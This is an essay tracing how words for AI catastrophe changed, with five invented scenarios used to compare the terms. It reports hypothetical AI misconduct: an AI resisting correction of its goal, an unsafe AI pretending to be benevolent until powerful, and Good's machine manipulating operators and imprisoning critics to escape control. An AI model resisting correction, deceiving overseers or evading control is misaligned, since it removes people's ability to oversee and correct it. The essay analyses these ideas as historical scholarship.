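# How the words for AI catastrophe changed, from "unfriendly AI" to "loss of control"

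## What a word for catastrophe commits its user to

The idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm to humanity, or end it, is older than the computer. A community working to prevent this has existed only since about 2000, and it has renamed the disaster several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, wrote about "Friendly AI" and its opposite, "unfriendly AI", in 2001. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized "existential risk" soon afterwards. "Takeover", "misalignment", "extinction" and "loss of control" followed, and company policies and statutes now use the term "severe harm".

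These terms mean different things, though a newcomer could easily take them for successive names for the same thing. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears severe harm may agree on every technical point about AI and still disagree about which events would prove them right, how early anyone could tell, and who should have prevented those events.

### Five kinds of term, and two questions

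"Unfriendly" and "misaligned" name a property of the machine, namely what an AI aims at or how it tends to behave. An AI could have that property for years while switched off in a laboratory. "Takeover" names an event, which has at least a rough date. "Foom", slang for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities through self-improvement, names a process. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) used the word in its title and published their dispute about it. A process term gives the speed and the mechanism but not the outcome, which could in principle be good.

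"Extinction" names a final state, and "severe harm" names a level of damage, usually with a number of deaths or dollars attached. Neither term specifies a cause. Extinction, for example, could result from an asteroid impact as well as from AI.

Each kind of term calls for different evidence. An engineer can look for a bad property before releasing a system, but may not find it. A court can check a level of damage afterwards by counting, but nobody could check extinction afterwards because there would be no survivors.

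Terms for catastrophe differ in whether the outcome must be irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, but severe harm need not be, since companies can rebuild after losing a great deal of money. Requiring irreversibility makes the word graver, but then accidents that people have already survived can count only as warnings. A speaker who drops the requirement can point to real incidents as examples, but has to explain why they resemble the disaster that originally worried people.

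The other question is who is at fault. One candidate is the machine. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", however, the Singularity Institute dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and located the danger in the scarce resources that humans need to survive. On that account, an AI that kills everyone is to blame in roughly the way a flood is, and responsibility returns to whoever built it. In other scenarios, the fault lies with the people who give the orders, or in a rivalry that no single party can safely leave. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a writer named Cade who described such a rivalry in 1966. In the future Cade expected, which does not require the machines to want anything, major nations would have to surrender "national control to mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that had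 already done so.

### Five test cases

Five invented cases make it easier to see where the terms part company.

- Case A. An AI with goals of its own kills every human being. It carries on with those goals afterwards.
- Case B. An AI seizes power over the world. People live on in comfort, without a say in how anyone runs it.
- Case C. Companies, governments and private citizens hand their decisions to AI systems bit by bit, each time for a sensible reason. There is no single event that anyone could point to as the moment when power changed hands.
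- Case D. A small group of people rules the world permanently through an AI. The AI obeys the group in everything.
- Case E. An AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) acts beyond its authority and damages several companies. Its operators stop it within days.

Only case A is extinction. Defining the danger as misalignment leaves out case D. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of "a particular entity", which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, the AI in case D is aligned with its owners, and their tyranny works because of that alignment. Case C doesn't need a misaligned machine either, since every system in it might do exactly what its buyer wanted.

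The descriptions also deliberately leave some details open. Case B doesn't rule out a successful revolt fifty years later, and case C doesn't specify whether people could still take their decisions back. Whether a term that requires irreversibility applies to these cases depends on those details. Case B also raises a question of values, because two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether comfortable people without power have suffered a catastrophe.

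### Control before AI safety

People described most of these outcomes long before there were specialist terms for them, usually with the word "control" or something close to it. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter by Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines, arguing that they develop as animals do, with usefulness to man in place of natural selection, and that people are therefore breeding their own successors. He expected a time when machines would "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

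Butler did not expect the machines to kill anyone. They would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce, so they would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and people would probably be "better off" than in their wild state. This outcome is case B without the seizure of power, but it comes about as in case C, because Butler had people growing more subservient "day by day" as more of them spent their lives tending machines. He gave the machines no evil passions, and had people doing this to themselves because it was in their interest.

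Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he added, the objection proved that "the mischief is already done". Butler was joking, but his reply gives quite a good test of irreversibility. An arrangement has become permanent when people could no longer end it even if they decided to.

In his timeline, lukeprog files Butler's letter under "existential risk to humanity". In Bostrom's sense, that modern phrase covers extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Butler's domesticated humans survive, and he thought they might even improve. Their loss of supremacy may be drastic enough to count, but that is the disputed point about case B, and anyone who uses the newer label assumes it without argument.

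Alan Turing knew Butler's idea from *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that includes an expanded version of the letter. In a 1951 talk, Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and concluded: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". The heading lukeprog gives this passage uses the phrase "machine takeover", which is again a little more definite than the original. Turing described no seizure of power and left open what would happen to people afterwards. In another talk that year, the harm he had in mind was to human pride. He thought that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel "greatly humbled". His phrase "take control" fits cases A and B, and also C if control can pass gradually.

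Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, asked how control would fail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control". It had done so by finding weightings and tactics that its maker hadn't foreseen, not through an uprising.

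Speed made this dangerous because people who supervise a fast machine may understand what it was doing only when it has finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly brakes after the car has hit the wall. Wiener compared their situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position. An off switch therefore helps only if someone knows in time to use it.

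He combined this with a second problem, the choice of goal. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If an army trains a machine for push-button war on war games whose rules for victory don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener warned that if people can't interfere once the machine is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". So he blamed the people who set the purpose and then failed to keep up.

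The bottle factory shows that "control" has two meanings. Butler and Turing were writing about machines that gain control over people, whereas the factory is out of its owner's control but doesn't control anyone. Its owner is ruined while the rest of the world carries on, so the example is much closer to case E than to anything in Butler. People can lose control of a machine on any scale and for any length of time, and sometimes they regain it within hours. Wiener himself mixed the two meanings, since he also wrote that "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" was coming nearer. Modern definitions of "loss of control" still differ on whether people can regain it.

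The phrase has never been exclusive to people who worry about AI. The subtitle of Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) already described technics out of control as a theme in political thought.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The modern worry differs from Wiener's factory because it involves a machine cleverer than its makers at nearly everything. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, gave the main argument for expecting such a machine to arrive suddenly. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The explosion would lead either to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human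 beings.

In 1965 I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form, which Burden reproduces. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design still better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

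"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises establish that each machine can improve on the last, but not how long each improvement takes. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits inside two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. Both series are consistent with Good's premises. A machine that surpasses any single person also may not surpass the thousands of engineers who design computers together, although copying the machine might close that gap quickly. The mathematician John von Neumann had been more careful in 1949, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. He argued that automata below a critical level of complexity produce only simpler automata, while above that level the process can become explosive "if properly arranged".

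"Superintelligence" has since replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Bostrom defines it, as Burden reports, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". This is slightly weaker than Good's definition, which covers every field, but neither definition mentions goals or power. Calling something a superintelligence therefore doesn't imply a catastrophe. Neither does "intelligence explosion", which describes a process that could end well or badly. "Singularity" was similarly neutral. The writer Vernor Vinge used it in 1993 while warning of the "physical extinction of the human race", and the futurist Ray Kurzweil later used it for something he looked forward to. People who wanted to refer specifically to the bad outcome therefore needed another word.

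In 1965, Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that people almost always leave out this condition when they quote him. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, for example, ends its quotation just before the condition. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's institute. People also tend to leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, in which he declared that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He therefore thought that not building one would be deadly.

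By 1970 Good was relying less on the machine being docile. Some people proposed keeping control of its power supply, and Good replied, in a passage from lukeprog's timeline, that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, choose older men who didn't fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. In the same paper he imagined what would follow "if the machines took over and men became redundant and ultimately extinct". Takeover, redundancy and extinction are separate stages in that clause, and a society could in principle stop at either of the first two.

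### The terms by date

The dates below mark an early or influential use, and several are approximate.

| From | Term | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Friendly AI, unfriendly AI | Property | An advanced AI whose actions benefit humans; one whose actions do not |
| 2002 | Existential risk | Final state | A risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential |
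| Mid-2000s | Singleton | Final state, good or bad | A world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level |
| 2008 | Global catastrophic risk | Level of damage | A risk of very great harm worldwide, from which recovery may be possible |
| 2008 | Foom, hard takeoff | Process | A very fast rise of an AI's abilities through self-improvement |
| 2014 | AI takeover | Event | AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes |
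| Mid-2010s | Misalignment | Property | An AI's goals or behaviour do not match what its developers or humanity intend |
| Early 2020s | Disempowerment | Final state, or the process leading to it | Humanity loses its say over its own future, whether or not anyone dies |
| 2023 | Extinction, as the headline term | Final state | The death of all humans |
| 2023 | Loss of control, as an official term | Event or process | AI systems operate outside human control, with or without a way back |
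| 2023 | Severe harm, critical harm, catastrophic risk | Level of damage | Damage above a level stated in a company policy or a law |
| 2025 | AI security, in place of AI safety | None of the five; a field of work | The name that some governments now prefer for work on AI risks |

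## Friendly and unfriendly AI

In 2001 the term for an AI disaster was "unfriendly AI", the negation of "Friendly AI". The Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an almost book-length document, on 15 June 2001. It defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that have advanced far enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. It treated catastrophe as what happens when builders fail to achieve this.

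A program that only plays chess falls below that threshold. The definition has no upper limit, so it also covers machines far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because it would stop working as the AI improved. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force. He called assumptions like this "conservative" in the engineer's sense. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

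### What the capital F was for

Yudkowsky wanted the capitalised word "Friendly" to cover any outward behaviour by an AI that a human would roughly call friendly, without implying any particular design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. An AI could therefore be Friendly without being warm or conscious, and a polite AI could still be unFriendly.

In late 2009, editors of LessWrong's wiki page *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* argued over whether to write "unFriendly" or "Unfriendly". Vladimir Nesov found the odd capital "a little too much". An editor called Wedrifid replied that confusing the technical term with ordinary unfriendliness was the kind of error that could lead to human extinction. Wedrifid had a point, because someone who hears "unfriendly" will look for hostility, and the term was supposed to cover every superintelligence that misses the standard, including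 those that aren't hostile. The capital F could signal the technical meaning only in writing. Another editor asked Yudkowsky about the spelling at a meetup and reported that he favoured the capital F.

Yudkowsky's usual short description of Friendly behaviour included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". His working assumption was that an AI should do nothing to people against their will, and should otherwise try to grant their requests. Even killing was not automatically unFriendly, since a doctor may give a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it.

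He admitted that this was a summary for humans, not something a programmer could type in. He thought that getting particular decisions right was a small part of the work, and that the problem unique to Friendly AI was building a machine that *wants* to learn what Friendliness is. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction published a few weeks before the full document, gives the example of an AI whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green, in a factory that switches to red. The AI predicts that it will paint fewer cars green if it accepts the new goal. That is bad by its current goal, so it resists the change. The introduction proposes that the AI instead treat its goals as uncertain guesses about something its programmers know more about. A correction from them is then useful information, like being told that the sky isn't blue at night.

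### Film villains and the Riemann Hypothesis

Skynet in the *Terminator* films and the agents in *The Matrix* are unFriendly, because only behaviour counts and they behave appallingly. But Yudkowsky thought them hopeless as predictions. Rebellion, in his account, needs a creature that resents its low status, and humans resent theirs because their ancestors competed in tribes for food and mates. Machinery that took evolution millions of years to assemble will not turn up in source code by accident. He guaranteed that even an AI in the middle of exterminating humanity wouldn't make a speech about how humans had had their time. (He did concede that one cliché was fairly realistic: a newborn AI taking over the global computer network in five minutes.)

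So the films could be right about the outcome but wrong about the AI's motive, and the motive affects what engineers should do. People who expect an AI to rebel will add many restraints. Yudkowsky thought these would come too late to matter: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

His alternative to Skynet was an AI asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the Solar System, including people, into computing hardware. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing a version of this from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He described two ways it could happen.

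An AI that cares about people might fail to look far enough ahead. It wants the proof because a person asked for it, so a plan that kills that person defeats the purpose, a blunder like putting on shoes before socks. Even a crude check would help, such as estimating how many grams of matter an action will affect and thinking longer when the total is large. Yudkowsky wasn't very worried about this version because he expected any AI able to rebuild the Solar System to notice the problem, and he expected programmers to see plenty of harmless blunders in the laboratory first.

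The catastrophe could also happen because the programmers made the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, which Yudkowsky thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers want the proof as a means to other things, and none of them wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. The AI receives the goal without that context. More hardware slightly improves its chances of success, and it has no other goal that counts against using the Earth, so even a minute improvement justifies converting the Earth into hardware. The same reasoning applies to many other goals that benefit from computing power or raw material, which is why Yudkowsky called the conversion of human bodies a "convergent" subgoal.

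*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned that a broad range of AI designs could appear safe at first and still cause human extinction after an intelligence explosion. An unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because otherwise its makers would destroy it and it would never reach its goals. If so, good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of safety. In 2001 Yudkowsky had described a similar "Nightmare Scenario", in which an early error goes unnoticed until the AI is clever enough to hide it, but he had treated it then as the exception.

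### Building the right one first

In this vocabulary, catastrophe is an engineering failure by designers who may have meant well. The 2001 glossary defines "failure of Friendliness" as a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to take unFriendly actions.

Unlike "extinction" and "severe harm", "unfriendly AI" also had a positive counterpart, "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky wrote that success could bring arbitrarily large benefits and failure could do arbitrarily large harm. The benefits and harm needn't be equal, but anyone who accepts that both could be unlimited has a strong reason not to give up on AI, because giving up would forfeit the benefits and leave humanity to face other inventions without AI's help. Yudkowsky was particularly worried about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He argued that AI should come first, because a Friendly AI would do more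 to make nanotechnology safe than safe nanotechnology would do to make AI safe.

In his policy chapter, he gives a minus to regulation and to relinquishment, the proposal that humanity should not develop the technology at all. He gives a plus to "selective support," which meant choosing the technology one likes and speeding up its development.

Yudkowsky opposed regulation partly because he expected legislators to pick the wrong rules. Every mandatory feature he had heard proposed was meant to be "unbreakable" or "absolute", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and he thought such features guarded against an AI rebellion that would never happen. He also doubted that a court could check compliance. An inspector can verify that a self-replicating device encrypts its own blueprint, but can't easily verify that programmers have avoided rationalising when they explain morality to an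 AI. He compared this to a law requiring well-structured code, which would lead people who didn't understand structure to write code that only looked structured. He thought a review board could help only if one of the leading projects was even less competent than the board. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with another part of the chapter, where Yudkowsky argued that growing computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. With enough computing power, "any good hacker" might be able to build an AI. The leading project then need not have the best researchers, and a review board looks more useful. He concluded instead that people should build Friendly AI soon after AI became feasible, before the gap between the two widened.

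Yudkowsky's argument against relinquishment was a reply to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, who had written in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed, and that a humanity united enough to renounce AI could more easily end world hunger. If most countries banned the research, he argued, AI would come within reach of the states that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and eventually of a lone hacker. He suggested that advocates of relinquishment first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons as a test case, since these have few or no civilian uses.

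Yudkowsky also thought that frightened people compare risks badly. In his invented example, one policy has a 95% chance of leading to a 90% existential risk and a supposed 5% chance of leading to no risk. The other has a certain 20% risk. People may prefer the first because it might avoid the risk altogether, although its total risk is 85.5%. The example supports building AI only if building it is the 20% option, and he offered no measurement to show that it was.

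The chapter ends by recommending selective support for Friendly AI, either through independent efforts or by supporting the Singularity Institute, which had its own Friendly AI project. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still described promoting Friendly AI as the institute's "primary approach". They doubted that anyone could easily enforce a restrictive global treaty, because AI promised both enormous benefits and an advantage over competitors.

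This evidence suggests that "Friendly AI" was a term for builders and their potential funders, and was of little use to legislators. The 2010 paper, however, includes methods for international cooperation in its list of useful research, and warns of an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. The institute had not come to support regulation, but it no longer treated politics only as a source of bad rules.

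### Actions, motives or results

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", kept the good possibility alongside the bad in its title. In its best-known sentence, the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms" that it can use for something else. The 2001 glossary had already described a superhuman unFriendly AI taking people apart for "spare atoms", but the 2008 sentence made the point about indifference memorably, without requiring readers to learn what "unFriendly" meant.

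The definition also shifted from actions in 2001 to motives by 2010, when Friendly AI was AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". Yudkowsky and colleagues justified the emphasis on motives with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Inspecting the machine could not prove that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it might show that Deep Blue searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. They likewise hoped to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, since nobody could guarantee the results.

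Stability under self-improvement matters because an AI that rewrites itself could rewrite its motives. They used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now. An AI with good goals should protect them for the same reason, provided that it can predict what its changes will do. The car-painting AI protects its goal in the same way, so stability is only a virtue if the goals are good to begin with or include a willingness to accept correction.

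The wiki defined Friendly AI by its results, as an AI with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". In 2010 an anonymous editor gave the counterexample of an AI that flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI destroys humanity, and if it lands tails, the AI solves an outstanding mathematical problem. Either way, it then destroys itself. By the wiki's definition, this AI would be Friendly whenever the coin landed tails. Nesov replied that one should judge a system by its expected results, not its actual ones, and defended the wording as a simplification. The editor pointed out that this reply conceded the argument.

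The institute needed the predictive sense of the word, because it wanted to influence designs before anyone switched them on.

### Objections to the word

People call dogs and websites "friendly," so the word sounds slight when the subject is the death of everyone on Earth. The technical definition doesn't help if a listener has already found the term amusing and stopped paying attention.

"Friendly" is also an odd word for Yudkowsky to have chosen, because friendliness is something one person shows another, and he devoted a long chapter to the mistake of picturing AIs as people. He answered that the word describes only behaviour, not what goes on inside the AI. This is consistent, but readers have to ignore the word's ordinary meaning while using it to work out which behaviour he had in mind.

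A more serious complaint is that a pleasant word makes a hard problem look settled, since nearly everyone favours friendliness but few could define it. Yudkowsky replied that people agree on more than philosophers suppose. If 95% of humanity thinks that an AI should not wipe out the species, programmers have "at least one definite target to aim for". He also argued that when a sceptic describes an AI misreading its instructions with horrible results, the example works only because the whole audience already knows that the results are horrible. This is a good reply for case A, but much less useful for a comfortable world in which people have lost power, because the audience would disagree about whether that outcome is bad. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves stressed that human values are extremely complicated and that people can't see this complexity just by looking inward. They added that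 an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticized the institute's guidelines in 2003. He objected that only an AI that was already superintelligent could work out what Friendliness meant, and that the institute had set no rigorous standard for the values that would guide the AI until then. He also thought it was a basic error to leave out the political process and trust the good intentions of the people building the machine. Hibbard had earlier proposed that machines learn to value human happiness, which they would recognize in faces and voices. Yudkowsky replied in the 2008 chapter that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Each man had found a real gap in the other's plan, but Yudkowsky's reply did not address Hibbard's point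 about politics, which holds whether or not Hibbard's own design would work.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had called the 2001 document the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and the institute printed his praise at the front. In 2010 he wrote a blog post against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that advanced AI would very probably end the human race unless someone designed it to be provably safe. He accepted that AI carried risks, but said he had never seen a convincing argument for so high a probability. The terms "Friendly" and "unfriendly" encourage the idea he was disputing, because they leave no obvious name for anything in between.

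Before "AI alignment" began to replace "Friendly AI" around 2015, LessWrong's editors counted an AI as neither Friendly nor Unfriendly if it was too weak to be a superintelligence or if its effects depended on how people used it. They also suggested "Proto-Friendly" for an AI that is dangerous now but will become Friendly as it modifies itself.

### The five cases

Case A, in which an AI kills everyone and carries on with its own goals, is the standard example of unFriendly AI.

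Case B depends on how the AI uses its power. Yudkowsky separated absolute *physical* power, which he expected the first superintelligence to have at least potentially, from absolute *social* power of the kind a dictator exercises. He called only social power definitely unFriendly. He even thought it likely that a Friendly AI would set up a Sysop, a superintelligence acting as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Nobody could kill, harm or alter anyone else without permission. People would otherwise be free to live as they liked, but they would have no vote on the underlying arrangement, which is uncomfortably close to case B. Yudkowsky would have answered that an AI has no evolved tendency to abuse power, so the usual human reason for spreading power may not apply. That answer will not satisfy someone who values self-government for its own sake.

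The vocabulary is even less useful for case C, the gradual handover. Yudkowsky listed as a benefit of Friendly AI that people could hand over decisions they keep getting wrong because of bias. In his view, nothing is wrong with the handover itself, but it matters who receives the decisions. If the systems in case C are ordinary commercial products that never make their own plans, his definition doesn't apply to them.

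The runaway agent in case E has taken unFriendly actions, although its operators recovered. Yudkowsky reserved "catastrophic failure of Friendliness" for an AI that stops wanting to be Friendly, so he would not have applied the term here merely because several companies suffered. An agent that ruins a company through a miscalculation may learn from the mistake and become safer, but one that no longer wants to be Friendly is a catastrophic failure even if it has never harmed anybody.

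Case D, a permanent tyranny run through an obedient AI, is the hardest to classify. Yudkowsky's definition seems to make the tyrants' AI unFriendly, because a Friendly AI grants requests only as long as this doesn't hurt anyone else. He also wrote that the institute was not trying to make an AI "that takes orders from some particular team of programmers". He wanted a mind more like Martin Luther King, one that would eventually give its makers' morality no more weight than anyone else's.

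But nobody in case D made an engineering mistake. The designers wanted an obedient AI and built one, so failed design doesn't explain the catastrophe. The remedy, "Build the right one first", protects people from tyrants only if the winners of the race are willing to build a machine that will refuse their orders, and the winners in case D were not. Under LessWrong's exceptions, this AI wouldn't even count as unfriendly, because its effects depend entirely on the people giving it instructions.

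## Existential risk

In 2001, the term "existential risk" appeared alongside "unfriendly AI." It described the size of a disaster, whatever the cause, rather than a kind of machine. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, arrived at the term by sorting dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster or find ways to cope with it. A "terminal" disaster kills them or permanently cripples them, so that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for.

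| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom used "terminal" more broadly than "fatal". His examples include a life sentence in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people, so the last box in the grid covers more than extinction. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

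The word "risk" is used loosely here, and can include a disaster that later proves impossible. Some people worried that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the disaster out with the knowledge of the time. By this standard, a speaker can call superintelligence an existential risk without showing that anyone will ever build it. How much anybody should worry depends on the probability.

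The idea of human extinction is older than the term "existential risk". Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article based on an interview with the historian, quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 called failing to prevent extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Moynihan distinguishes extinction, which would probably be an avoidable and meaningless accident, from religious apocalypse, which happens for a reason and after which conscious life usually continues somewhere else.

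### Dating the term

Bostrom's paper came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002, on 1 March according to Oxford University's repository. *Existential risk*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, dates the term to 2002. But the paper's heading mentions a first version from 2001. Bostrom presented an earlier version in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he notes in a footnote that he wrote his advice on defence budgets before the attacks of 11 September.

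*Creating Friendly AI*, released in June 2001, already quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk word for word. Yudkowsky adds that most forms of unFriendly AI would be a "Bang", Bostrom's name for sudden extinction, and that "badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth of the eleven bangs on Bostrom's list, as it is in the published version.

The copy of *Creating Friendly AI* that MIRI distributes is a later typesetting, and it cites "Bostrom (2002)", so someone must have updated the citation after the June 2001 release. They could also have added the whole passage, but that seems unlikely. Yudkowsky's next argument, about how frightened people misjudge existential risks, depends on the term, and a page or so later he gives the speed of computer chips as of March 2001. Bostrom's bibliography also lists "Friendly AI 0.9", a draft that circulated before the June release. The two men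 had evidently been reading each other's drafts, so 2001 is the better date for the term's first use and 2002 for its formal publication.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, taking their names from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends and from the title of a book on general relativity. He defined three of the classes in terms of "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than people today.

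- Bang. Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or through a deliberate act.
- Crunch. Human life goes on, but humanity never becomes posthuman, perhaps because it has used up its resources or because a world government has stopped technological progress for good.
- Shriek. Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
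- Whimper. A posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything that people value.

AI appears under two of these headings. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is a bang, in which the builders mistakenly give the machine goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. Bostrom's example is an AI that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, and he refers readers to Yudkowsky for the analysis. "Flawed superintelligence" is a shriek, which he describes in a single sentence as a badly programmed superintelligence taking over and carrying out the faulty goals it was given.

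The programmers make the same mistake in both entries. An engineer who found the faulty goal before anyone switched the machine on could already call the machine unfriendly, but would have to predict what sort of world it would leave behind to say which class of existential risk it belonged to.

(Bostrom thought the version familiar from the mass media, a conventional war of extermination between people and robots of roughly human ability, extremely improbable.)

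### The five cases

Case A, in which an AI kills everyone and carries on with its own goals, is a bang on Bostrom's list, although his wording doesn't fit it very well. He wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humanity", and the AI in case A is intelligent and comes from Earth. Bloom and colleagues quote an explanation from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. It might be one if the machines' lives were far worse than human lives. Whether case A counts therefore depends on what happens afterwards. An AI that spends eternity calculating has presumably destroyed everything of value. But if its successors lead richer lives than any human, the definition leaves room to argue that killing eight billion people was not an existential catastrophe.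 Few people would accept that argument, and Bostrom was plainly thinking of the machine that only calculates.

In case B an AI rules and people live in comfort without a say. If a revolt succeeds fifty years later, the episode was endurable. If the AI's rule is permanent and it builds a posthuman world that realizes only a little of what people could have wanted, the outcome is a shriek. An AI that only holds humanity back forever is harder to classify. In a footnote to his list of crunches, Bostrom says this could be something other than a shriek only if the machine is too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. If the AI gives people no vote but otherwise lets them become nearly anything they like, case B may not be an existential catastrophe, though someone who considers self-government a large part of humanity's potential will disagree.

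Case C, the gradual handover of decisions, had no clear place in the vocabulary of Friendly AI. Its nearest match among Bostrom's categories is a whimper. In his main example, artificial minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them is very fast. Minds that spend everything on growth outcompete those that spend some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies". The activities that survive may be ones that nobody today would value, and they may not even involve consciousness. Nobody seizes power in this process. Bostrom warned that it might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so people might have to prevent it from starting. But a whimper requires a posthuman civilization and an irrevocable decline. If the people in case C are still ordinary humans who could take their decisions back, their problem is endurable in Bostrom's terms.

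Bostrom described something very close to case D, permanent tyranny through an obedient AI. Under "repressive totalitarian global regime", he noted that a small group could form a world government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. This is a shriek "depending on what those values are". The AI's obedience made case D hard to call "unfriendly", but it makes no difference here because the definition depends only on the outcome. Permanent rule by a small group with excellent values might therefore not count as a shriek, though people who object to tyranny as such would still object to it.

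The runaway agent in case E is neither global nor terminal, but it could still be evidence about a larger catastrophe, just as small asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate the danger from big ones. Bostrom thought most serious existential risks had no precedent of this kind.

Bostrom wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In his example, if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity is an existential disaster if it takes eighty years, because nearly all of them will have died before it arrives. By the same reasoning, the 150,000 deaths that then occurred every day were part of a shriek already in progress. Someone with this view could call a long delay to AI an existential risk, while someone who cares mainly about distant generations could call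 haste one, and Bostrom declined to settle the matter.

### What changed in 2013 and 2020

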